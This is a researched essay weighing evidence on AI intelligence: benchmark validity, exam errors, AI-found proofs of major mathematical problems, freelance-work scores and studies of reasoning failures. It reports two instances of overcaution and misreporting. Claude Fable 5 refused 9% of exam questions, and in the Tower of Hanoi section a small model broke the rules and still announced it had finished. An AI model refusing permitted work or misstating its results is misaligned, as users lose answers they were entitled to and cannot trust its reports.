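In psychology, a test has construct validity if it measures the ability it is supposed to measure. One way to check this is to see whether scores on two mathematics tests correlate more closely with each other than with scores on a history test. If all the tests correlate equally with one another, a high mathematics score may show that a model is good at tests in general, but it is not evidence of a separate mathematical ability.

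*Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, a master's thesis from Oxford, applies this idea to 4,395 downloadable models from a public leaderboard. The leaderboard closed in March 2025, so the results are historical. The tests are 19 sets of multiple-choice puzzles on tasks such as counting objects, detecting sarcasm and judging logical arguments. The average correlation between scores on two sets was 0.64. It reached 0.93 for two sets that both involve recalling attributes from a list, and fell to 0.11 between a set about sports and one about who is lying. Scores on similar tests therefore tended to be more strongly correlated, as construct validity requires.

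Some of the correlation comes from the models' size, measured by how many adjustable numbers (parameters) they contain, because larger models do better at almost everything. With size statistically controlled, the average correlation fell to 0.48. Nothing in people corresponds to this effect of size, as the thesis points out, which is one reason not to apply the methods of human testing to models unchanged.

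The thesis therefore builds size into its statistical model. In simplified form, with a single ability θ, the first step is

θ = *w* × ln(*n*) + ε

where *n* is the number of parameters, *w* is how strongly the ability grows with size, and ε is whatever size does not explain. A second formula turns the ability into an expected score:

score = *c* + (1 − *c*) ÷ (1 + e^(−α(θ − β)))

Here *c* is the score from pure guessing, β is the difficulty of the test, and α is how sharply it separates stronger models from weaker ones. On a test with five options, *c* is 0.2. If α is 1 and β is 0, a model with an ability of 0 should score 60%, one with an ability of 2 about 90%, and one with an ability of 4 about 99%. The same 2-point gain in ability therefore raises the score by 30 points in the middle of the range and by 8 near the top. The full version has five abilities, which each test can draw on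 in different proportions, and allows for errors specific to a single test.

A conventional linear analysis that did not adjust for model size found one dominant ability behind 72% of the variation that the tests shared. The thesis's own statistical model found three substantial abilities, accounting for 41%, 36% and 14%. The tests that depend most on the first involve simple counting and parsing, those that depend most on the second involve common sense and sarcasm, and those that depend most on the third involve keeping track of several steps. The thesis concludes that the single dominant ability in the conventional analysis was just an effect of model size.

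Its results don't quite support that. A version with the curved formula but without size gave almost the same division, 41%, 37% and 14%. Replacing the straight lines with curves therefore seems to have broken up the dominant ability, and adding size changed little. This matters for inferring general intelligence from correlated scores, because the number of abilities researchers find may depend on the shape of curve they choose.

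The thesis also tested whether the abilities could predict results on a new test. It left out one of the 19 sets at a time, used the weaker 80% of results on that set to learn how it related to the abilities, and then predicted the top 20%. The average squared error was 1.16, compared with 1.47 for an existing method and 3.56 for predictions from size alone. The difference between 1.16 and 1.47 could easily be due to chance (*p* = 0.64), although the abstract presents it as an improvement. But both methods did much better on average than size alone, so a model's scores on some tests help predict its scores on others. These data can't show whether they also predict its performance outside multiple-choice puzzles.

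### Humanity's Last Exam

Humanity's Last Exam is a benchmark of 2,500 very hard academic questions. Nearly 1,000 specialists contributed questions on topics such as ancient Palmyrene script, hummingbird tendons and the pronunciation of Biblical Hebrew. Mathematics makes up 41% of the exam. According to Riemer and Peter, the organizers tried every question on leading models and rejected any that a model answered correctly.

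This rule helps explain the very low scores in early 2025, when GPT-4o got 2.7% and OpenAI's o1 got 8%. It may also explain a little of the later rise, because a question that the first models missed partly through bad luck will be easier, on average, for a new model that makes different mistakes. But the rise has been far too large for that to be the main reason. By January 2026, Gemini 3 Pro Preview had reached 38.3%. More recently, *Humanity's Last Exam*, a results page from the independent testing company Artificial Analysis, lists Claude Fable 5 first with 55.5% and Claude Opus 5 second with 54.9%. Riemer and Peter attribute the progress up to January to developers cramming for the test, but their article gives no evidence that distinguishes cramming from real improvement.

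Claude Fable 5 holds the current record, but refusals complicate its score. *Claude Fable 5's Benchmark Problems*, which gives the model 53%, reports that it refused 9% of the questions. When it refuses, an older model, Claude Opus 4.8, answers instead. Counting refusals as wrong could therefore lower the score by up to 9 points. That would be reasonable for a customer who needs an answer, but a refusal doesn't show whether the model could have answered.

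The exam also contained many errors. In *HLE-Verified*, Zhai, Wang and colleagues (2026) had outside experts review every question and answer, compared the official answers with repeated attempts by several models, and left the final decision to their own specialists. They accepted 668 of the 2,500 items unchanged, revised 1,143 (some only in the explanation that accompanies the answer), and could not settle the other 689. Eight leading models scored 7 to 10 points higher on average on the corrected exam, and 30 to 40 points higher on items whose question or official answer had been wrong.

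If the models gained nothing on the other items, these figures would mean that about a quarter of the exam's items had a faulty question or answer. Even someone who knew everything might then score only about 75% on the original exam. The figures may be biased in the models' favor, because Zhai and colleagues work for Alibaba, which develops the Qwen models, and because they used disagreement with models as one sign of an error. But human experts made the final decisions, and an exam this close to the limits of knowledge was likely to contain mistakes.

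A score of 55% on this exam is hard to compare with a human score. Probably no individual would come close to it, since nobody is a specialist in hummingbird anatomy, Semitic scripts and advanced mathematics at once. But almost every question can be answered by the person who wrote it, so the thousand people who set the exam would together probably score much higher than the model.

### Tests that avoid some of these problems

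Defenders of benchmarks can reply that researchers have designed tests around these weaknesses. A model can't have memorized questions written after its training ended or never published. ARC Prize tested GPT-6 Astra on unpublished games for this reason. Astra also scored 100% on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn known software flaws into working attacks, but it might have read about the flaws in training. OpenAI therefore built another version from flaws that came to light between June and August 2026, and reports a substantial improvement there too.

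Software can also check some kinds of answer without relying on an official answer that may be wrong. For example, running an attack on a program shows whether it works. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) reports that the new model formalized the proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in 30 hours. Formalizing a proof means writing it in a language that lets a computer verify every step, so a fluent but mistaken argument would fail the check.

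This reply works well against contamination and faulty answer keys, but less well against the problem of construct validity. OpenAI describes ExploitBench and another benchmark, ExploitGym, as tests of the same skill, but Astra scored 100% on one and 42.4% on the other. Even if both scores are accurate, it is unclear how good Astra is at attacking software. Tests with checkable results also favor the kind of work on which reinforcement learning is most effective.

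*SuperARC*, by Hernández-Espinosa, Ozelim and colleagues, tries to avoid using any questions designed for people. Its software generates number sequences of increasing complexity, and a model has to continue them or write a formula or program that produces them. Testers can always generate new sequences, which makes the answers hard to memorize. A program that just prints the digits it was given reproduces the sequence without having found any rule, so such programs are counted separately. The language models named in the paper, such as Claude 3.5 Sonnet, are old, and they tended to produce longer and less structured solutions as the sequences became more complex.

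Hernández-Espinosa and colleagues do not necessarily expect people to do well on the sequences in their test. A benchmark designed without assumptions about humans may be fairer to machines, but it can't show that machines are more intelligent than humans until people have taken it too.

Another part of the reply is that scores on different benchmarks are correlated. If models had merely learned the answers to particular tests, success on one would do little to predict success on another. This argument has some force, and the Oxford thesis confirms that scores on one test help predict scores on others. But larger models probably also remember more of what they read, so contamination could raise scores on many public tests together. Strong results on new questions are therefore better evidence than correlations between scores on old ones.

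### From separate abilities to intelligence

Even if a set of tests measured abilities fairly in both people and models, whether those abilities add up to intelligence would depend on the definition. A broad enough collection of scores would come fairly close to what Legg and Hutter mean by intelligence, but it would leave out the efficiency that matters to Chollet. "Humanity's Last Exam" also says that high accuracy on its test "would not alone suggest autonomous research capabilities or artificial general intelligence".

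A combined score also depends on which tests are included and how much each one counts. Artificial Analysis' *Claude Fable 5.2 (max)* gives that model 65 on the company's Intelligence Index, the highest score of any model. The index combines nine benchmarks, which seem from their names to lean heavily toward programming, science and office work. One of them, HLE-Diamond, is a variant of Humanity's Last Exam, so its scores aren't directly comparable with scores on the original. Claude Fable 5 had already scored 64.9 on the index, but apparently with a different mix of tests, so the near-identical scores don't mean that the newer model made no progress. The index ranks only models, so it doesn't show whether either one is above or below people.

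## What models have done on new problems and in paid work

The mathematical results of late 2026 avoid the worst weakness of public benchmarks, because models could not have memorized proofs that did not exist yet. The results include solutions to two of the Millennium Prize Problems, each of which carries a $1 million prize from the Clay Mathematics Institute. How much credit the models deserve depends on what people contributed.

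### The Riemann hypothesis

Prime numbers, such as 2, 3, 5 and 7, become rarer further along the number line. A formula called the logarithmic integral, li(*x*), estimates how many there are up to any number *x*, and the Riemann hypothesis is equivalent to a limit on the error of that estimate. For every *x* from 2,657 upward,

|N(*x*) − li(*x*)| < √*x* × ln(*x*) ÷ 8π

where N(*x*) is the true number of primes. Up to a trillion there are 37,607,912,018 primes. The estimate is too high by 38,263, and the limit is about 1.1 million. Computers could confirm such cases forever without ruling out an exception further on, so mathematicians wanted a proof, and they looked for one for more than 160 years. Yates (2026), in *The fallout from the proof of the Riemann hypothesis*, notes that they had meanwhile proved hundreds of results that hold only if the hypothesis is true.

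On November 20, 2026, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof he found with an unreleased version of Claude. Its results include a generalized hypothesis about the primes in evenly spaced sequences such as 3, 7, 11, 15. The proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which software can verify every step of an argument.

A proof like this could still fail if the Lean statement doesn't mean what mathematicians mean by the Riemann hypothesis, if the code proves a subtly different statement, or if a bug in Lean lets an invalid step through. *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026), by the Lean and Mathlib communities, describes how volunteers ruled out all three within a day. The statement was already in Mathlib, Lean's main mathematics library, where experts had vetted it. Dozens of people compiled the code. Two separate programs confirmed that it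 proves exactly Mathlib's statement, and several checkers written in different programming languages accepted the proof.

Michael Rubinstein, a mathematician at the University of Waterloo, checked the proof separately. He reports in *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that all 175,187 files compiled, that the theorems rest only on Lean's three standard axioms, and that an independent checker found no errors in 1,484,729 declarations. The proof is correct, and few mathematical results have been checked so thoroughly so soon.

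The division of labor is less clear. By his own account, Alpöge saw how to combine two ideas that had worked in a simpler setting and steered Claude toward a similar situation in the full problem. Claude then did most of the technical work, much of it in areas Alpöge says he has not mastered, and he wrote that it "far outpaced me near the finish line". Quanta Magazine's weekly column *Transformation* concludes that the result, unlike other recent results from AI, seems to have needed Alpöge's expertise. He had planned since his student days to take up the problem decades later, and had tried to learn every tool that might help. Nobody knows how far Claude would have gone with a less expert partner or on its own.

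There is still no readable proof. Alpöge published a short sketch, which one expert told Quanta Magazine "reads like it was written by an insane person" and was worth taking seriously only because of the Lean code. Alpöge also wrote that a full written version was more than 250,000 pages long. *Human Mathematicians Can't Understand the AI Proof of the Riemann Hypothesis* (Landymore, 2026) reports that he later called this figure a joke, and gives the true length as 60,000 pages. *What does AI's proof of the Riemann hypothesis mean for mathematics?* (Forshaw, 2026) still gave the larger number on December 4.

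Much of that length was unnecessary. On November 25, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again using Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than half a percent of the original length. Rubinstein has also drafted a 265-page guide with the help of three AI systems, but it still leaves thirteen steps without a written proof. A proof that nobody can follow can still be correct, whether or not it shows understanding.

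On the day of the release, Ravi Vakil, a mathematician at Stanford, posted a 940-page draft proof of the generalized Riemann hypothesis that Alessandro Masullo had written without AI. According to *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026), another mathematician had already been reading the draft for months when it went online, and about eight hours later Vakil added that people using AI models had reported problems in it. The models were quick, though the human reader may have noticed the same problems earlier.

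### The Navier–Stokes equations

The Navier–Stokes equations describe how fluids such as air and water move. Mathematicians wanted to know whether a fluid that starts out smoothly can develop a singularity, meaning its speed grows without limit within a finite time. OpenAI announced on September 8, 2026 that this can happen. OpenAI's *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem* (2026) describes how a smooth outside force stirs a fluid at rest into a vortex that shrinks and speeds up while the total energy stays finite.

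About 10,000 agents found the proof in 88 hours, using an internal model that OpenAI calls significantly more capable than GPT-6 Astra. They could run code and read a stored copy of the web, and they sent each other 2.7 million messages. Astra then put the proof into Lean in another 17 hours.

OpenAI's staff managed the search much as a director would manage a very large research team, but they do not report supplying any of the mathematics. They chose the problem after hearing a rumor that someone had solved two Millennium problems. They told some groups of agents to prove that fluids always stay smooth and other groups to prove that they sometimes do not. After nearly 100 agents had solved a related problem about fluids without friction, staff moved agents from other problems to Navier–Stokes and gave them that solution. Later they collected the most useful findings from each group and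 passed them to the others.

The agents also built on recent human work. Quanta Magazine's *AI Has Solved One of Math’s $1 Million Millennium Prize Problems* (2026) credits Diego Córdoba and Luis Martínez-Zoroa, who had shown how to stack infinitely many well-behaved flows into one that develops a singularity. Their version needed an outside force that was not smooth, which the prize rules do not allow, so one difficult step remained. The agents' achievement is still significant, because human mathematicians also build on each other's work, and Córdoba and Martínez-Zoroa had not completed that step even though they knew their method better than anyone.

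Speed was one clear advantage. Astra put OpenAI's 166-page paper into Lean in 17 hours of clock time, though many copies of it may have been running at once. *The part of Navier-Stokes no one is talking about* (2026), a blog post, estimates that doing this by hand would take 132,800 hours of work. The estimate assumes 40 hours for a textbook page and 20 times as much for a research page (166 × 40 × 20), and the 20 is a guess. Even if the estimate is ten times too high, the work would take one person more than six years full-time.

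Torres describes a paper by Bastounis, Circelli and Hansen which shows that OpenAI's Lean code does not correspond to its written proof, so the two are apparently different arguments. The Lean code proves the theorem, but that gives no assurance about the written proof, which people would read to learn why the theorem is true. Brumfiel (2026) reports in *AI solved one of math's hardest problems. Humanity learned nothing (so far)* that mathematicians told NPR they had learned little from the solution.

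That may be changing. In November, Alpöge and Tristan Buckmaster of New York University used AI to prove that a singularity can form without any outside force. Tao, one of the world's leading mathematicians, writes in *Unforced Euler singularity, unforced Navier-Stokes singularity, and the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (2026) that the proof's general strategy is broadly clear and follows one of the routes mathematicians had expected to work, but that the proof still needs a proper write-up.

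### Two assumptions about algorithms

Some results have been easier to understand. The 3SUM problem asks whether any three numbers in a list add up to zero. The obvious fast methods take about *n*² steps for *n* numbers, and researchers had long assumed that no method could have a smaller exponent. They also assumed that no method for finding the shortest routes between all pairs of *n* places could have an exponent smaller than 3. They used both assumptions to argue that many other problems have no fast solution either.

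*Truly Subquadratic 3SUM and Truly Subcubic APSP* (Alman and Vassilevska Williams, 2026) refuted both. The exponent falls from 2 to 1.9992 for 3SUM and from 3 to 2.9995 for APSP. For a list of a billion numbers, the 3SUM improvement saves less than 2% of the steps, all else being equal, so the result's importance is theoretical.

*A simplified proof of polynomial improvements for 3SUM and APSP* (2026) appeared the same month. An internal Anthropic model produced the original proof, and two computer scientists then simplified and strengthened it. The model made the discovery and people explained it, which is almost the reverse of how mathematicians have tended to imagine working with computers.

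Some results needed even less human help. Torres cites a Quanta Magazine article that contrasts Alpöge's months of guided work with the 377 results OpenAI released in October, most of which came from a single prompt. These results are less famous than the Riemann hypothesis, but they are better evidence of what a model can do without guidance.

### Learning an unfamiliar puzzle

Mathematical proofs draw on a lot of prior knowledge, and models have more of it than any person. The ARC-AGI tests are meant to remove this advantage. They are based on François Chollet's view that intelligence is efficiency in learning new skills, so each puzzle has a rule the solver has not seen before.

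In the original version, from 2019, the solver sees a few pairs of colored grids in which the same hidden rule turns one grid into the other. The solver must work out the rule and apply it to a new grid. The rule might be to fill every enclosed area with yellow, or to continue a line until it hits a wall. The puzzles require only basic notions that nearly all people share, such as objects, counting and symmetry, and learning the answer to one puzzle helps little with the next.

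Older language models did very badly on these puzzles. In December 2024, a preview of OpenAI's o3, an early reasoning model, scored 87.5% using a great deal of computing power. In 2025, ARC Prize released a second version, whose puzzles combine several rules. The average human tester solved 60% of them, and leading models solved less than 5% at first. In February 2026, Google reported that Gemini 3 Deep Think scored 84.6% on the second version.

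The fixed format of both versions is a weakness because developers can generate large numbers of similar puzzles and train a model on them. The model's score then partly reflects that training instead of the skill Chollet wanted to test during the puzzle. The interactive third version, ARC-AGI-3, makes such preparation harder because its games hide both the goal and the rules, and players have to apply what they learn to harder levels. The score depends on the number of actions, so trying everything at random earns little even if it eventually works.

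GPT-6 Astra scored up to 99.9% on the unpublished games when its reasoning was preserved between moves. OpenAI estimates that the average human tester scored 48%. Astra's result is hard to explain by recall, and it is probably the best single piece of evidence that a current model can learn something new from very little experience.

However, the test measures only part of what goes into learning. It counts only actions, so a model can work through thousands of possibilities before each move without penalty. The games are also small and don't depend on other people, and the software shows when a player has completed a level, which is much clearer feedback than someone gets when starting a new job.

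### Freelance projects

Paid work is a good test because the tasks come from customers instead of test designers. The Remote Labor Index, which Mazeika and colleagues introduced in October 2025, contains 240 projects that freelancers had completed for money, including animations, architectural drawings, product designs, small video games and data analysis. The median project took a professional 11.5 hours and cost $200, and some took more than 100 hours.

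An agent receives the client's brief and accompanying files and has to deliver finished work. Human evaluators compare this work with the freelancer's. The agent's score is the share of projects for which they judge that a reasonable client would accept its work as at least as good. An almost finished animation with a broken sound file would normally add nothing to the score.

The best agent scored 2.5% when the index appeared. In November 2026, Anthropic's launch post for Claude Fable 5.2 reported scores of 41.3% for that model and about 21% for both Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Astra therefore failed about four in five ordinary freelance jobs, even though it nearly reached the maximum score on unfamiliar games.

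A score of 41.3% suggests that Fable 5.2 is slightly worse than the professional in each field, because parity is nearer to 50% than to 100%. If a second, equally skilled freelancer redid every project and judges simply compared the two versions, the second would be at least as good about half the time, or somewhat more often because ties count as successes. The real threshold could be a little lower, because the projects in the index are ones that a freelancer completed successfully.

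But no freelancer works in all of those fields. A good animator asked for architectural drawings would probably score close to zero, and so would most adults on nearly every project. The score of 41.3% is therefore evidence that the model is better than most people at this work, but no better than the specialists.

### The length of task a model can finish

For *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), METR, a nonprofit that tests AI agents, timed skilled people on a range of tasks, mostly in software, and then gave the same tasks to models. It measures progress by a model's time horizon, which is the length of task, in human working time, that the model completes in half of its attempts. A model with a five-hour horizon may need only 20 minutes for a task that takes people five hours, so the horizon does not measure how long the model can keep working.

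METR fits a curve to the results, which comes to

*p* = 1 ÷ (1 + (*t* ÷ *h*)^*k*)

where *p* is the chance of success on a task that takes people a time *t*, *h* is the time horizon, and *k* is how quickly success falls as tasks get longer. METR's estimates for Claude Opus 4.5, a model from November 2025, were 4 hours 49 minutes for a 50% success rate but only 27 minutes for an 80% success rate. These two figures imply a *k* of about 0.58, so each doubling of the task's length cuts the odds of success by a third.

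| Success rate required | Longest task for Claude Opus 4.5, in human time |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 hours 49 minutes |
| 80% | 27 minutes |
| 90% | about 7 minutes |
| 95% | about 2 minutes |

The figures in the last two rows come from extending the curve, and a few faulty tasks could distort them badly. A 50% success rate is useful to a programmer who can test the result and try again, but it would be unacceptable in most jobs. The 2025 model could do half a day's work or only a few minutes' work, depending on how much failure the user could accept.

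Newer models can do much longer tasks. METR put Claude Opus 4.6 at about 14.5 hours in February 2026, with a 95% confidence interval from 6 to 98 hours. The interval is wide because METR had few tasks long enough to challenge the model, and this problem gets worse with each new model.

People don't succeed every time either. METR bases a task's length on how long it took the people who completed it and leaves out failed attempts, much as ARC Prize does for its games. A 50% horizon of 14.5 hours therefore does not mean that people would always succeed at the same tasks. Comparing the reliability of models and people would also require the human failure rate at each task length.

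### From these successes to general superiority

The most serious objection to a general conclusion is that models' greatest successes cluster in areas where software can check the answer. Reinforcement learning works best there, and a checker also lets a model with a small chance of success on each attempt succeed by trying many times. If an agent finds a correct proof once in 1,000 independent attempts on average, the probability that 10,000 attempts will produce at least one is 1 − 0.999^10,000, or more than 99.99%. A proof checker such as Lean can then pick out the correct proof. Without a checker, the user has 10,000 answers, almost all of them wrong, and no quick way to tell which are right.

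OpenAI's agents shared their findings instead of working independently, so this calculation exaggerates the role of luck. The proof of the Riemann hypothesis still shows how much depends on the checker. Claude worked in areas where Alpöge could not judge its work, and experts could not understand the sketch. Without Lean, the reasoning in those 17 million lines would probably have convinced nobody, and rightly so. Law, history and management have no such checker, so a model with the same ability might produce equally good ideas there that nobody could tell from the bad ones.

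The Remote Labor Index is the best evidence against this objection, because people judge the projects and much depends on taste, yet the best score rose about sixteenfold in thirteen months. A weaker form of the objection still holds, because an evaluator can quickly judge whether a finished animation is better than a professional's, while the quality of a plan for a school or a company may take years to show.

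The cost of a result affects how often a model could repeat it. Sébastien Bubeck of OpenAI told Quanta Magazine that the Navier–Stokes effort cost several million dollars in computing. Willison (2026), in *On the Navier–Stokes Millennium Prize Problem*, calculates that the agents' output on all the problems OpenAI tried would cost $15 million at Astra's public prices, including about $6.5 million for Navier–Stokes. Ten thousand agents worked for 88 hours, a total of 880,000 hours, or 440 years of full-time work. A mathematician working alone uses far fewer resources. But the high cost is weak evidence against the models' ability, because mathematicians had worked on the problem for roughly 90 years and no one supposes that another $6.5 million in grants would have let them solve it in four days.

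Failed attempts also tend to go unreported, so a list of successes can't show how often a model fails on problems of similar difficulty. OpenAI set its agents to work on every open Millennium problem and a few others, and announced solutions to Navier–Stokes and the related problem about frictionless fluids. People had also chosen all the famous problems long before, and had decided that they mattered. Proving a conjecture is different from thinking of one worth 160 years of effort, as Bernhard Riemann did in 1859 when he saw that the primes might obey such a law.

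These objections are weaker because the successes span several fields and did not come from years of work on a single system, as those of chess computers did. Within three months, language models produced major results on prime numbers, fluids and algorithms, and general-purpose models also did well on games without instructions and on freelance design. This range supports the claim that the models have a broad ability. Yates goes further and writes that AI has now overtaken humans in "arguably the most difficult of human mental endeavours". This seems right for proving theorems that someone else has stated, at least when the model has a large budget and sometimes an expert guide. But models are not necessarily ahead in easier endeavors, because a task's difficulty for people is a poor guide to its difficulty for a model.

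Models are also improving impressively fast, but that is mainly evidence about future models. Even if the best score on the Remote Labor Index passes 50% next year, Fable 5.2 will still have been slightly worse than the professionals in 2026.

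## Errors in reasoning

People who doubt that models are intelligent often point to simple problems that models get wrong. How strongly a mistake supports that doubt depends on what caused it. Reasoning here means reaching a conclusion from available information through steps that support it. It can fail in three ways.

A reasoner may not know the rule a problem requires, like a pupil who has never learned long division. A reasoner who knows the rule may still misapply it. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (Studdiford and Lupyan, 2026) cites an experiment in which people who could state the difference between odd and even numbers often mistook 798 for odd. A reasoner may also manage each step but lose track in a long series of them, which is why almost nobody can multiply two 40-digit numbers mentally.

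*Large Language Model Reasoning Failures* (Song, Han and Goodman, 2026), a survey of earlier research, groups failures by whether they occur in informal reasoning (everyday and social judgment), formal reasoning (logic, mathematics and programming) or embodied reasoning (about the physical world). It also divides them into fundamental failures, which come from how models are built and trained and affect many tasks; limitations in a particular domain; and robustness failures, where a trivial change to the question changes the answer.

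This classification often doesn't show whether a model lacks the rule, but one of the survey's examples offers some evidence. Models tended to get the first digit of a long product right and the last digit wrong. The last digit should be the easiest to get with the school method, since in 4,837 × 2,659 it depends only on 7 × 9. Estimating the product would give the right first digit but the wrong last one, so those models were probably estimating.

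Song and colleagues say that language models still make errors in counting, arithmetic with long numbers, combining two known facts, and keeping new information separate from old. But the newest models they name are o1 and o3-mini, from 2024 and early 2025, so the list describes earlier models. Counting letters is also a questionable test of reasoning, because a model receives words as tokens rather than letters.

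### The Tower of Hanoi

The best-known evidence of reasoning failure comes from a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to the third peg one disk at a time, never putting a larger disk on a smaller one. Moving *n* disks means moving the top *n* − 1 out of the way, moving the largest, and moving the others onto it. Each extra disk therefore doubles the number of moves and adds one, so *n* disks need 2^*n* − 1 moves. Three disks need 7 moves, eight need 255 and ten need 1,023.

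In *The Illusion of Thinking* (2025), Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues at Apple gave this puzzle and three others to reasoning models from early 2025, including o3-mini, DeepSeek-R1 and Claude 3.7 Sonnet. In Checker Jumping, red and blue pieces on a line must swap sides. In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat, and no actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too. Blocks World involves rearranging stacks of blocks. The researchers ran each model 25 times at each puzzle size and checked every move with a simulator.

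In puzzle tests by Shojaee and colleagues, ordinary models did as well as reasoning models or better on the smallest puzzles. Reasoning models did better on medium-sized puzzles, and the accuracy of both kinds fell to zero on large ones. In the Tower of Hanoi, Claude 3.7 Sonnet was nearly perfect with five disks, but with eight, models typically made their first mistake around move 40. As puzzles approached the size at which accuracy collapsed, the reasoning models wrote less reasoning, even though they were well below their output limit. Giving them the solution method made almost no difference. The researchers concluded that the models had not developed general reasoning abilities and might be facing "fundamental barriers".

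Lawsen (2025), in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking*, a reply written largely by Claude Opus, made three objections. The clearest was that River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs when the boat holds three people, so models were marked as failing puzzles that can't be solved. Apple's revised paper drops those cases but points out that its models already failed with three pairs, which need only 11 moves, so length is unlikely to explain that failure. Not every model at the time had this problem. Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, found that Gemini 2.5 Pro had little trouble with a two-person boat, or with 100 pairs and a four-person boat. It struggled mainly with four or five pairs and a three-person boat, where few sequences of moves work.

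Lawsen's second objection is that the models ran out of space for the answer. At about 10 tokens per move, an allowance of 64,000 tokens is enough for 12 disks but not 13. However, eight disks need only about 2,550 tokens, and Lawsen concedes that the collapse comes well before the limit. He suggests that models stop early on their own, and quotes one that did so "to avoid making this too long". Stopping early can't explain illegal moves near the start. When Dellibarda Varela and colleagues asked Gemini 2.5 Pro for only a few moves at a time, so that it didn't need to write a long answer, it still began to fail at about eight disks.

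The third objection was that models could solve the puzzle by writing a program. Lawsen asked several models for a short program that prints all 32,767 moves for 15 disks, and reported very high accuracy, though from few trials. This is good evidence that the models had the rule in some form, but weaker evidence that they could have worked it out, because programs for the Tower of Hanoi are common in textbooks and on the web.

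### Small errors over many steps

A sudden collapse can look like the point where understanding ends, but small errors can produce the same pattern. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, propose that slight inaccuracies in how a model weighs earlier tokens add up until one of them produces a wrong token. If there are two directions in which errors can go, their formula simplifies to

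accuracy = 1 − e^(−1 ÷ (*r* × *c*²))

where *c* is the length of the task and *r* is a small noise rate. With an *r* of 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100, 22% at 200 and 6% at 400. The reasoner is equally good at all four lengths. Across eight repetitive tasks and 200,000 prompts, the general formula mostly fitted the results of three models well, although it failed completely in one case.

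Mistakes can also lead to further mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models the plan and the knowledge for a long task, so that they only had to carry it out. The models made more errors when the text they were working from contained their own earlier errors, though writing out reasoning reduced this effect. In an extreme example from *BeyondBench* (2025), a small model that had been given the rules of the Tower of Hanoi broke them at move 23 of 127 by putting disk 5 on top of disk 3, then made 40 more moves and announced that it had finished.

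If carrying out the steps is the difficulty, correcting each step should remove it. Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues (2025), in *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors*, asked for one move at a time, showing the model only the current position. They repeated each request until one answer was *k* votes ahead of every other. If a model is right with probability *p* and its errors are independent and all favor the same wrong move, the chance that the wrong move wins is

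1 ÷ (1 + (*p* ÷ (1 − *p*))^*k*)

Without voting, a model that is right on 99% of moves would get through 1,000 moves without an error about once in 23,000 attempts. If a move needed a lead of four votes to be chosen, the model would choose wrongly about once in 96 million moves, so it would probably get through a million. The actual system solved the puzzle with 20 disks, which takes 1,048,575 moves, without an error. It used fairly small models that were not trained to reason step by step. But people had divided the task into steps beforehand, and many real tasks don't come already divided.

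This also changes the meaning of Apple's finding that supplying the method did not help the models. Shojaee and colleagues found this surprising, since following a method should be easier than finding one. But if the models already had the method and failed at carrying it out, supplying it should make little difference.

Newer models still have the same weakness, at least without tools. *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (Koplow, Galanti and Poggio, 2026) tested GPT-5.6 Sol and Claude Opus 4.8 on formulas that combine yes-or-no inputs. The model receives the terms of the formula found so far and 32 new examples, and has to identify which three of the 12 inputs make up the next term. A random guess would be right one time in 220. To find the answer, the model has to work out what the known terms contribute to each example and cancel it. With 127 known terms, about half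 of them active in each example, that takes roughly 2,000 small checks.

| Known terms | Sol, no code | Sol, with code | Opus, no code | Opus, with code |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 15 | 10 of 10 | 10 of 10 | 6 of 10 | 10 of 10 |
| 127 | 3 of 100 | 50 of 50 | 3 of 100 | 49 of 50 |
| 255 | 1 of 100 | 44 of 50 | 0 of 100 | 49 of 50 |

Four of Sol's six failures with code at 255 terms were server errors. The formulas were random, so the models could not have remembered the answers and needed a method for solving the problem to write a working program. In a further experiment, Koplow and colleagues let two small models solve one step with code and then turned off code execution for the next. The models got fewer than 1% of those next steps right, although the working program was still in their context. They evidently had the rule but could not carry it out without running code.

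Apple's team objects to tools on principle and compares using them to using software in an exam meant to test integration by hand. This objection makes sense for a study of the network alone, but a comparison with people should include the model's normal tools. Neither Apple nor its critics tested whether people could write out the 255 moves of an eight-disk Tower of Hanoi with no pegs to look at, and most people would probably make a mistake.

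The Apple study shows that models of its time were unreliable over long chains of easy steps, but it doesn't show that models cannot reason. Koplow and colleagues show that much stronger models are still unreliable in this way. The weakness matters most in long tasks that nobody can turn into a program, such as keeping a complicated legal argument consistent.

### Conditional statements in four languages

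Models can also make mistakes in a single short step, or at least answer differently from people. In logic, "if *p*, then *q*" is false only when *p* is true and *q* is false, so *q* can be either true or false when *p* is false. In conversation, people also infer what happens when *p* is false. "If you mow the lawn, I'll give you $50" suggests that you won't get the money if you don't mow. "If you're hungry, there's pizza in the oven" suggests that the pizza is there whether or not you are hungry.

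*Tracing the ongoing emergence of human-like reasoning in Large Language Models* (Morosi, Pantelidou and colleagues, 2026) tested whether 25 models make these inferences and compared them with 313 native speakers of Catalan, English, Italian or Spanish (76 to 81 per language). Each critical item had a short text stating that the condition was false, followed by a question about whether the second part was true. When the lawn had not been mowed, the expected answer was that Paul did not get the money. When John was not hungry, the expected answer was that there was pizza.

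People gave the expected answer about 88% of the time for promises like the one about the lawn, but only 57% of the time for statements like the one about pizza. Results were similar in all four languages. Twelve models, including GPT-5, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, mostly kept to the logical meaning. Gemini 2.5 Pro gave the expected answer for 11% of the promises and 3% of the statements like the pizza one. Eight other models treated every conditional as "only if". One of them, Llama 3.3, therefore gave the expected answer more often than people did for the promises (97%), but for only 17% of the statements like the pizza one.

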